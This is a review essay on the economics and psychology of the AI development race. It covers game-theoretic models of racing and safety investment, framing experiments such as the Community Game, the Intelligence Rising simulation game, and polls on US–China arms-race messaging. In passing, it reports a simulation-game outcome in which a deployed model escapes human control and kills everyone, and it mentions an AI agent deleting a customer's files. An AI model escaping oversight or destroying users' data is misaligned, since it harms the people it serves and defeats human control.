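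*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that a state values its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures a rivalry that resembles enmity. In this model, safety work slows capability growth, so each state does as little of it as possible. But the formula has no term for accidents, so a state that followed it would neglect safety even if ψ were zero. The result comes more from omitting the harm that safety work prevents than from rivalry.

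An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, puts the harm back in. Its target is the claim that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent for AI, because building an AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so that no agreement could work unless the chance of doom were well above 50%. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm if the winner loses control of its AI, and q the chance of that happening. If neither side builds the AI, both get zero. If one side builds it alone, it can expect (1 − q)W − qD. This is worse than zero whenever

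q > W / (W + D)

Above this threshold, each side would rather hold back if the other does, which makes the race an assurance game. The threshold is 50% if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement might be possible.

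Readers replied that W could be enormous. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see a choice between dying at a normal age and living almost indefinitely, and would accept a high risk of doom for the longer life. The essayist conceded that company executives might think this way but doubted that government officials do. Another reader proposed a game in which the AI is disastrous for everyone, whoever builds it. Whatever the rival does, holding back is then at least as good as building, so neither side needs to trust the other. The essayist answered that this happens only if doom is certain, or if an AI built by the losing side could also cause it.

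The essay also finds that the harm from losing has no effect on which game the two sides are in, which seems to contradict the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues. The results differ because the two models define restraint differently. In the essay, nobody builds the AI if both sides hold back, so nobody loses. In the RAND model, careful countries still build it, only more slowly, and one of them still comes second. Emphasizing how bad it would be to lose is therefore more likely to undermine an agreement to go slowly than an agreement to stop.

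Even in the essay's model, the more each side fears losing, the more trust an agreement needs. Suppose the chance of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to do so. If losing is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 67%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, and finds that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter racing. A player choosing between deploying first and letting a rival do so faces the same catastrophe either way, so it cancels out of the comparison. This holds if the player is sure that somebody will deploy. The essay's argument depends on the possibility that nobody will, and much of the dispute is about how seriously to take that possibility.

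Developers' incentive to race may also change as the technology advances. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that each decide when to stop developing for good. While the danger is small compared with the profit from further progress, each firm continues whatever the other does. Once the danger is large enough, each would stop if the other did, but neither wants to stop first. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* finds a similar pattern with fixed strategies. Racing is the only equilibrium if constant corner-cutting carries a risk below about 52%, caution is the only one above about 92%, and both are equilibria in between. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds that self-interest can favour a moratorium even between a frontrunner and a laggard.

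Fudenberg and Koh find that if each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, both stop after a limited distance. But if firms learn this slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. Racing until disaster can also happen if each firm suspects that its rival is a type that will never stop, whatever the danger. When this suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even between two firms that would both have been glad to stop. The claim that China (or a particular company) will never slow down is an example of this suspicion, and it can do harm even if it is false and nobody's payoffs change.

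Faster monitoring does not always help, because it also reduces what a developer loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. When trust is moderate, a small improvement in monitoring can break an agreement to stop at once, and a larger one can restore it.

Developers could also slow down without stopping. In September 2026 Amodei called for such pacing, so that safety work can keep up with gains in AI capability. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, the danger is greater and the firms are more patient. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research is almost as fast as the fastest possible development, so the firms may still need to coordinate.

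### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that developers imitate whatever seems to be working, whereas the models above assume that they calculate what to do. It simulates 100 developers, who race in pairs and tend to adopt the strategies of those that earn more. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and some follow them in the first round and then copy their opponent's previous move.

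Each race takes W rounds. Every round brings a small benefit b, and finishing first brings a large prize B. Skipping precautions saves a cost c and makes a developer s times as fast, but it creates a chance r of a setback that wipes out the developer's gains. A follow-up, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), gives the payoffs for a single round before counting setbacks and detection, when precautions only reduce a developer's earnings. If b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5, two safe developers earn 1 each, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe developer earns 0.6 and the unsafe one earns 2.4.

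In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. Two safe developers share it, and so do two unsafe ones, who reach it s times as fast but lose it with probability r. The two are better off both being safe than both being unsafe if s(1 − r) < 1, or equivalently if r > 1 − 1/s.

Imitation favours safety only at a higher risk. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, three times as much in total. Safety therefore spreads only if 3s(1 − r) < 1, or r > 1 − 1/(3s).

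If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the thresholds, developers would all do better by taking precautions, but imitation leads them to cut corners, so a rule requiring precautions helps them all. Above 78%, they take precautions without a rule. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that requiring precautions does more harm than good, because speed is worth the risk. But this calculation averages the developers' gains and ignores everyone else, so it should not reassure the public. The paper finds the same thresholds when the racers share the setbacks.

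The results depend on the length of the race. If the prize is 10,000 and each round brings a benefit of 4, the prize is worth 100 per round in a race of 100 rounds but 0.01 per round in a race of a million. In the longer race, developers care mainly about the income from each round, and those that copy their opponents can punish corner-cutting for long enough to discourage it. At a setback risk of 60%, unsafe developers take over the population in short races but lose out in long ones.

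Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result with a version of their model in which countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. In the example above, accelerating against a careful rival gained a country 16 and lost it 10. Suppose that mutual care also gives a country 1 more in each round without AGI than accelerating alone would. Both countries can keep being careful if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below one in seven. If they think the chance is higher, mutual care breaks down.

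A belief that the finish is close can therefore encourage haste even without hostility. Someone who wants to calm a race may get further by questioning the claim that "it will all be decided in two years" than the claim that "we must beat them."

### More companies, more danger?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents the most direct model of competition between companies. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. According to the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), the model assumes that firms believe coming first is enormously valuable, and that a catastrophe hurts every firm, whether or not it took part.

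If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. As an invented example, suppose winning is worth 10 if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe is worth −20 to everyone, and the chance of one is 40%. The winner can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so every firm would prefer that AGI never arrived. But a firm that stays out while a rival wins can expect −8, so anyone who thinks AGI is coming regardless would rather be the winner. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely ask for regulation that binds their own companies.

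Restricting firms' resources does not always reduce the danger. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but below the critical number of firms it can also make them safer, because they have enough for both speed and precautions. Above that number, it increases the danger. A firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, and a cautious public project can have the same effect.

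*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three authors, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. It found that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more reduces recklessness. In its model, the technology becomes stronger as developers loosen their restrictions on it, and the loosest restrictions anywhere determine the chance of catastrophe. Loosening restrictions slightly helps a developer most when it has only one rival. If the chance of winning is proportional to strength, loosening restrictions by 1% adds 0.25 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning against one rival, but only 0.09 points against nine.

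In the 2026 model, an extra competitor divides the industry's resources further and moves more of them into speed, while in the 2025 model it makes any single developer's recklessness less likely to benefit that developer. Neither result justifies supporting or opposing a merger between AI companies until someone has checked which mechanism applies.

Polborn also finds that if a small technical advantage is decisive enough, all developers drop all restrictions, even if each values winning far less than it fears catastrophe. The military framing encourages the belief that a small advantage is this decisive, through its idea of a decisive strategic advantage. The developers also all end up with the same restrictions, at a level that depends only on the one that most wants to win, so persuading nine out of ten companies to think of AI development as a shared project would achieve nothing in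 this model if the tenth remained desperate to win.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three reasons developers may go too fast: the contest itself, impatience, and the fact that much of the harm from a disaster falls on others. Either of the last two could make a developer go too fast even if it had no interest in beating anyone, and calmer language about rivals would not affect those two reasons.

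### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also produce a race to the top, in which companies raise safety standards because good practice wins staff, customers or reputation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI system to other businesses. These businesses bear the losses when the system misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the supplier invests in safety so that it can charge more. Competition among the businesses generally increases this investment, but they are the supplier's customers, not rival developers who might be racing to release.

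Economists have found that competition can make products in general either safer or less safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews this work and finds that companies take too little care when customers can't see how safe a product is, so legal liability could help. If customers can see it and the products are close substitutes, companies may compete on safety, and can even spend more on it than it is worth. But safety research is often a fixed cost that a company pays before selling anything, so having more competitors means fewer sales for each company and a smaller return on the research. Studies of actual liability rules also give mixed results, and some find that stricter liability had little or no effect on safety.

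The race to the top is most plausible for harms that fall on the customer. A business will notice if an AI agent deletes its files and may move to another supplier. It has much less reason to pay extra to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone equally, including competitors who bought the cheaper product. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that private liability can deter racing where the threat of a shared catastrophe can't, because liability falls on the company that took the risk. Sharing the prize can also deter racing, because it reduces the gain from coming first.

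A secure lead also helps safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader takes every precaution once its lead d is at least as large as the laggard's enmity e. People who want their own country or company to stay ahead for the sake of safety are relying on a similar argument, and it is coherent. It requires a lead large enough to make catching up pointless, which has to be measured, and a leader willing to use that lead to take precautions. Denouncing the rival to extend the lead could defeat the purpose, because it may raise e faster than d.

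### Where the payoffs come from

The modeller chooses the payoffs in each of these models, and the results can't establish that real people hold them. Nobody has measured the enmity of an AI company or a defence ministry. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same view of the risks and benefits, although disagreement about the risks is one of the main obstacles to an agreement. The thresholds therefore depend on the assumed payoffs. For example, 10% is the point at which holding back together becomes possible if officials think that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good.

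The models also leave out one possible effect of framing. Two contests with the same payoffs, information and beliefs have the same equilibria, whatever they are called. If the word "race" makes people reckless without changing what they want or expect, only experiments with people can detect it. This omission matters most in an assurance game, where careful and reckless outcomes are both equilibria and the payoffs alone do not determine which will occur. A shared description of the situation could affect the outcome there much more than in a prisoner's dilemma.

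Executives' statements offer a little evidence about which game they think they are in. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed that he would prefer that. Taken at face value, Hassabis's answer fits an assurance game, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma would take advantage of the others' pause. But that player would also have reason to give the same answer, because it would benefit from convincing its rivals to stop.

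## Behavioural experiments and simulation games

Researchers have given people identical games under different names to test whether the name alone can change behaviour. It often does, though less reliably than the best-known result suggests.

### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

Liberman, Samuels and Ross asked pairs of people to play a prisoner's dilemma several times for real money. They called it the "Wall Street Game" for some pairs and the "Community Game" for others, but the payoffs were the same. *The Name of the Game* (2004) reports two such experiments, one with American college students and one with Israeli pilots, in which the name had a large effect on how often people cooperated. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), which reviews this research and adds a new experiment, lists cooperation as 34.6 percentage points higher in the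 Community Game among 48 players. In a 1993 version, players of the Community Game cooperated more than twice as much as players of the Wall Street Game.

The researchers also asked other people to predict what the players would do, based on the players' reputations. These people greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name, and the reputations did not predict who cooperated. Anyone who blames a company's recklessness entirely on its chief executive's character may be making a similar mistake.

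Later comparisons gave mixed results. The table uses figures from the same review.

| Names compared | Year | Players | Extra cooperation under "Community" (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community and Wall Street | 2004 | 48 | 34.6 |
| Community and Stock Exchange | 2009 | 93 | −0.5 |
| Community and Stock Market | 2012 | 448 | 18.5 |
| Community and Banker | 2015 | 52 | −8.9 |
| Community and Stock Exchange | 2020 | 204 | 10.7 |

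The two largest tests found more cooperation under the community name, but the difference was much smaller than in the original 2004 study, which probably overstates the usual effect. Names also seem to matter less in larger groups than in pairs.

Most of the studies that found no effect compared a name with a neutral description rather than with an opposing name. If framings of AI work the same way, dropping the word "race" may achieve less than replacing it with a description of a shared project.

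A name can also have opposite effects on different audiences. Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, describe an experiment in which the word "community" increased contributions to a common pot in Switzerland but reduced them in Germany, probably because the German word, *Gemeinschaft*, has worse connotations in Germany than in Switzerland. The phrase "AI race" might likewise have different connotations for American and Chinese officials.

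Eriksson and Strimling also mention a 1974 study in which people cooperated more when the researchers described the game as "international negotiations" than as "economic bargaining". This is weak evidence about the military framing, since "negotiations" sounds much friendlier than "arms race". But it suggests that describing a contest in economic terms is not necessarily gentler.

### How a name could change what people do

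The name of a prisoner's dilemma should not affect how a purely selfish player acts. But many people are conditional cooperators, who are willing to cooperate if they expect others to. In the new experiment in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, 60% to 77% of participants under each name were conditional cooperators. For them, the game is effectively an assurance game, and a name that changes their expectations can change the outcome.

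*Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a game's name affects behaviour through these expectations. Players cooperated more in the "Community Game" than in the "Stock Market Game" when both chose at the same time. The difference disappeared when one player moved after the other, and also when only one player controlled their own move.

A player who moves second doesn't have to guess what the first player did. If the word "community" made people want to cooperate, it should have affected this player too. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that names help people coordinate by changing what they believe about each other, not what they want.

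*Social framing effects in leadership by example* (Cartwright and Drouvelis, 2024) found a case in which the community name reduced contributions. In the game, one member of a group contributes first and the others decide whether to follow. Contributions were lowest when the researchers used the community name and called the first person a "first mover" rather than a "leader". The first movers gave less, and the others gave less in response. An earlier version, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), reports that the effect of the name disappeared once the analysis controlled for players' beliefs about each other. The name had the opposite effect to that in the 2012 experiment, but it again seemed to work through beliefs.

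Eriksson and Strimling are less convinced. They suggest that taking turns may make a game feel less like teamwork, which would be a different reason for the community name to lose its effect. They admit that this is speculation. They also point out that people may infer what others will do from their own choices, so a correlation between beliefs and cooperation doesn't show that the beliefs came first.

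Their own experiments raise a problem for testing race language against neutral language. When they described a game without naming it, more than three-quarters of the participants who played for money said that it reminded them of teamwork, and those who said so contributed more than the rest. People told only that they are developing a technology alongside a competitor might similarly assume they are in a race. Comparing them with people who read the word "race" would then understate the effect of thinking of AI development as a race.

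The effect of a name can also take several rounds to appear. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports on an experiment with 188 people in Zurich. In groups of four, each person decided how many of 20 points to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. When people played once, they gave an average of 11.2 points in the Community Game and 11.5 in the Wall Street Game, an insignificant difference.

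Participants then played ten more rounds, with new partners each time. Average contributions were 11.2 points in the Community Game, 7.4 in the Wall Street Game and 8.3 when the researchers called it "Game". Contributions did not differ significantly in the first round, but then fell much faster in the Wall Street Game. The community name sustained cooperation mainly among people who had shown in an earlier task that they cared about other people's earnings.

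This is suggestive, because AI companies make release decisions repeatedly and watch how their competitors behave. But the researchers ran only two sessions under each name, and the people in a session influenced one another, so one unusually cooperative session could account for much of the difference.

### An AI race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han simulated an AI race by pairing people online and asking each to represent a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it forward by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

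The company with the most steps at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a little in each round, and choosing Unsafe paid 1.4 units more than choosing Safe, whatever the opponent did.

A player who chose Unsafe development and then won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

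In two of the three groups, these risks gave pairs a strong collective reason to be careful. The table shows each player's expected earnings over nine rounds, the average length of a race under these rules.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61 units |
| 60% | 59 units | 27 units |
| 90% | 59 units | 7 units |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions before collecting the data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how those people played. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time.

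The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first two groups behaved. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests people did pay some attention to the risk. But the groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in behaviour was significant in a simple comparison but not in the main regressions, which controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk.

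The paper's central findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high in one of the main regressions. The preregistered version of the analysis gave a smaller estimate, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe mainly when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and even this result was significant in only one of the two most detailed regressions. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again.

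The rules also allow a simpler explanation than fear of losing. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could collect the extra 1.4 units per round at no risk. When the maximum risk was 90%, a player could even earn more by losing. If one player chose Unsafe in all nine rounds and the other chose Safe once and then Unsafe eight times, the second player would lose by half a step and keep 16.6 units, while the winner could expect only 11.8. A real AI company in second place has no such protection, because it can still cause an accident.

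The experiment can't show whether competition makes people less careful, because everyone had an opponent and the same prize to win. It can't show the effect of race language either, because everyone read the same instructions about technological supremacy. In the notation used earlier, it provides evidence only about S(high, race), with no other condition for comparison. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that one player's move is associated with the other's reply but hasn't been shown to cause it, because each choice depends on everything that happened before it.

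The naming experiments did not involve technological safety, and the AI race experiment, which did, kept the language fixed. Repeating the race with neutral instructions for half of the pairs would test whether the language affects safety. Varying the size of the prize as well would let researchers compare the effect of the language with that of the competition.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, analyse 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8–12 players, who came from AI companies, think tanks, universities and other organisations. In at least 39 games, some of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

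The players form four teams, two representing the governments of the United States and China and two representing technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research effort. For example, the American government might block chip exports while a company recruits researchers and works on safety. Teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have done, and they can keep some moves secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often using dice.

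The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as the steam engine or farming did. If a team deploys it, a dice roll helps to determine whether it is safe. Several patterns recurred:

- Companies almost always raced each other when their research was public. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it themselves until the end.
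- Companies usually sided with their own governments, which divided the world into American and Chinese blocs.
- In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind launched an attack to stop the leader from deploying its AI.
- Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and at least one party usually tried to break it.

No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered this option in almost every game. Many of the players already knew about the risks of AI, and some worked on reducing them. Players were sometimes more cautious earlier in the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pausing before reaching the most advanced AI often led to better outcomes, although they consider such decisions perhaps less realistic.

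Players representing the Chinese government took safety at least as seriously as those representing the American government. But most of the players were from Europe and North America, so this is better evidence of how they imagine Chinese leaders than of how Chinese leaders would behave.

### How the game may prompt racing

Some of the racing probably comes from the game's design. Each team has its own victory conditions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as "implicitly zero sum". They designed it so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. They also made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, partly to persuade players who might be underestimating the speed of progress.

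The game may make agreements look more fragile than they are. After the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each of them whether it wants to comply or defect, which could prompt players to consider cheating. The game also ends soon after someone deploys the most advanced AI, so a team that cheats near the end has little reason to worry about its reputation. Finally, players suffer no harm themselves if they destroy humanity in the game, and they may find that ending more entertaining than a successful inspection regime.

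Facilitators also sometimes discourage racing. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When no team spent anything on safety research in one turn, the moderator warned that an AI catastrophe was only a matter of time and said they might stand a chance if they collaborated. The teams continued to race. One eventually deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped human control and killed everyone.

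*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which describes an early version of the game, lists raising awareness and exploring plausible futures among its aims. According to TIME, the rules are built on the belief that powerful AI will arrive soon and will probably be dangerous. Gruetzemacher told the magazine that he wanted players to leave with a more visceral sense of how quickly things could go wrong. This is a reasonable aim for a teaching exercise, but it makes the game's outcomes poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

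The evidence also depends heavily on the judgment of the three facilitators, who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the analysis. They had completed standard report forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied partly on memory. All the games used essentially the same core rules. No comparison group played with the same technology but different victory conditions or a less competitive description of the situation.

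Intelligence Rising is more useful for finding possibilities that planners may have missed, such as an attack by the bloc that is behind. After seeing such attacks repeatedly in the games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a safe outcome might require a prior agreement guaranteeing each state's autonomy, whoever developed the technology first. The games can't show how often real governments would attack, but they give a reason to work on such an agreement.

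Simulation games could also spread the framing they are meant to explore. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that playing can greatly change people's beliefs about AI, and that running the games made the researchers themselves more worried about a race leading to war. The White House has used similar methods. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that officials began a scenario exercise in 2022 to anticipate American and Chinese decisions about AI, including by "playing them against each other to see how the race might unfold".

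Officials who play simulation games that present the future as a contest between two countries may come to expect one, though this need not make them careless about safety. Sullivan grew more concerned during his time in office that AI could go catastrophically wrong, and he argued that the United States would need safety to gain anything from winning.

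## Survey experiments and opinion polls

Survey experiments measure which policies people favour after reading different descriptions of the same problem. These preferences are further from a release decision than the choices people make in laboratory games with money at stake. But survey experiments reach many more people, and they can test arguments that politicians and campaigners use.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

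The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city and asked what the city should do. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The two reports had the same statistics. Of the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The others proposed social reforms such as better schools.

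In a second experiment, changing a single word had almost as large an effect (71% and 54%). But when the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first, it no longer affected which aspects of crime people wanted to investigate. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. If so, the word "race" should have the most effect in a headline or the opening of a briefing.

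Only 3% of the students in the first experiment said the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the statistics instead. This makes private papers harder to use as evidence, because thinking of AI development as a race could affect a company's decision even if its minutes hardly mention a race.

The metaphor's effect is fairly small. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, people chose from a list of measures instead of suggesting their own. The metaphor still affected their choices, with effect sizes (Cohen's w) of 0.17 and 0.15, where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 is medium.

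Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the effect. They ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and added a neutral version that described crime as a "problem". The largest experiment had 1,026 participants, enough to probably detect a small effect. On a scale from 0 (preference for reform) to 2 (preference for enforcement), the average was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the neutral version.

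In the two experiments that also measured people's views beforehand, participants moved towards enforcement after reading either version of the report. In the American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Steen and colleagues suggest that simply reading about crime causes this shift. However, the questions differed slightly, since the one beforehand was about the country's ten largest cities and the one afterwards was about the fictional city. If Steen and colleagues are right, a news story about Chinese AI could affect readers' views even without using the word "race".

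Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that people had come to interpret one of the answers differently. People used to see neighbourhood watch programmes as enforcement, but by 2014 they saw them as closer to reform. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified this answer, the metaphor effect appeared in the largest of the failed replications. Reclassifying answers in someone else's data is weaker evidence than a fresh test, but they also ran a new experiment without the disputed option and found the effect again.

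A smaller German replication had a similarly ambiguous result. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and found a barely significant effect (p = 0.034) in a one-sided test. They excluded the quarter of answers that favoured enforcement and reform equally. When they counted these answers as the original study had, the effect was no longer significant.

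The metaphor probably has some effect, but it is small enough to appear or disappear with reasonable changes in how researchers classify the answers. A single word is therefore unlikely to change many people's minds about AI policy. It could still matter in a close vote, or if people hear it every day for years, which none of these experiments tested.

### War and race as metaphors for climate change

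Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) compared the words "war" and "race" directly in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*. They asked Americans (3,000 of them, according to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*) to read a short article about reducing carbon emissions. One version described a war against climate change, another described a race against it, and a third called it an issue.

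People who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than those who read about a race, and were more willing to change their behaviour to conserve energy and resources. Those who read the neutral version tended to fall in between. The word "race" may therefore create less urgency than neutral language.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, because nobody loses a race against climate change to a rival. Urgency about climate change is also a reason to deal with the danger, whereas an AI race creates urgency to release a technology that may be dangerous. The closest equivalent to a "war on climate change" would be a war on AI accidents, which is not what the military framing describes.

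Alarm also doesn't necessarily lead to action. *The climate battle in America* (Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz, 2025) found that war metaphors alarmed Republicans but that Democrats were more likely to act. Stronger vocabulary may not even cause alarm. The Conversation's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* (2024) reports that a survey of 5,137 Americans found no evidence that terms such as "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" increased people's sense of urgency or support for climate policies.

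### A warning about an AI arms race

In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested three arguments about an AI arms race on 2,000 Americans. GovAI (2019), the Oxford research centre where they worked, published the results in January 2019. Everyone first read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more, and each of the other three groups read one additional message:

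- The nationalist message argued that the United States should invest much more in AI to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo in which an American security official described China's programme as a "21st Century Manhattan Project".
- The war-risk message warned that the two countries might deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control. It quoted Elon Musk's view that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
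- The common-humanity message gave the same warning about military AI, but quoted Stephen Hawking on both the dangers of AI and the possibility of creating it "for the good of the world".

Participants then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should "invest more in AI military capabilities" to keep up with China, even if this risked worsening the arms race. The other was that it should "work hard to cooperate with China" to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The table gives the weighted answers from GovAI's *Appendix B*, leaving out people who were neutral or didn't know.

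| Message | Agreed with investing | Disagreed with investing | Agreed with cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

The only clear change was in the war-risk group. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the message reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The share who agreed fell by only about 3 percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose by 6, so the 27% figure does not mean that more than a quarter of supporters changed their minds.

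The 27% is the drop in the average answer on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Scoring the published answers this way, with "don't know" set to the overall average as the researchers did, gives about 0.61 for the control group and 0.45 for the war-risk group. The drop is only 0.17 points on a scale that spans four points, or about 0.15 standard deviations, which is a small effect.

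The result may also be partly due to chance. The researchers compared three messages with the control group on two statements, and only one of the six differences stood out. A rough calculation from the published answers gives it a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. The common-humanity message contained the same warning about military AI and had no such effect. Musk's mention of a world war may explain the difference, but one experiment isn't enough to tell.

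The nationalist message is a fairly pure example of the military framing, yet support for military AI was no higher among the people who read it. One possible reason is that many Americans already thought China's AI research was strong. In another part of the survey, 53% of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or best in the world, compared with 46% of those asked about the United States. Another possible reason is that the control group had also read about an arms race, so the nationalist message added little.

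Because all participants read this introduction, the experiment can't show how an arms race framing affects people compared with a neutral one. It compared only arguments about what to do in a race. It also had no questions about testing AI systems before release, although its description of cooperation included common safety standards.

Many participants didn't regard military investment and cooperation as alternatives, and accepting that there is a race did not stop people from supporting cooperation with the rival. The correlation between answers to the statements on military investment and cooperation was close to zero (−0.05), and slightly more negative (−0.12) in the war-risk group, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*. Participants thought cooperation with China was more likely on making AI safe and aligned with human values than on the other four issues in the survey, and put the likelihood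 at 48% on average.

### Safety or a lead over China

These answers date from 2018, well before ChatGPT, and opinion has changed since. According to AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI surveys, 83% of respondents agreed in 2018 that AI "requires careful management", compared with 91% in partial results from 2023.

Enthusiasm has probably fallen too. In AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025), 25% of Americans polled in January 2025 were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 18% in a June 2026 poll. But the 2025 question mentioned only the growth of AI, while the 2026 question was whether people were "more excited about the growth of AI, or more concerned about the risks", which may have prompted a few more people to think about risks. The second poll also included only likely voters.

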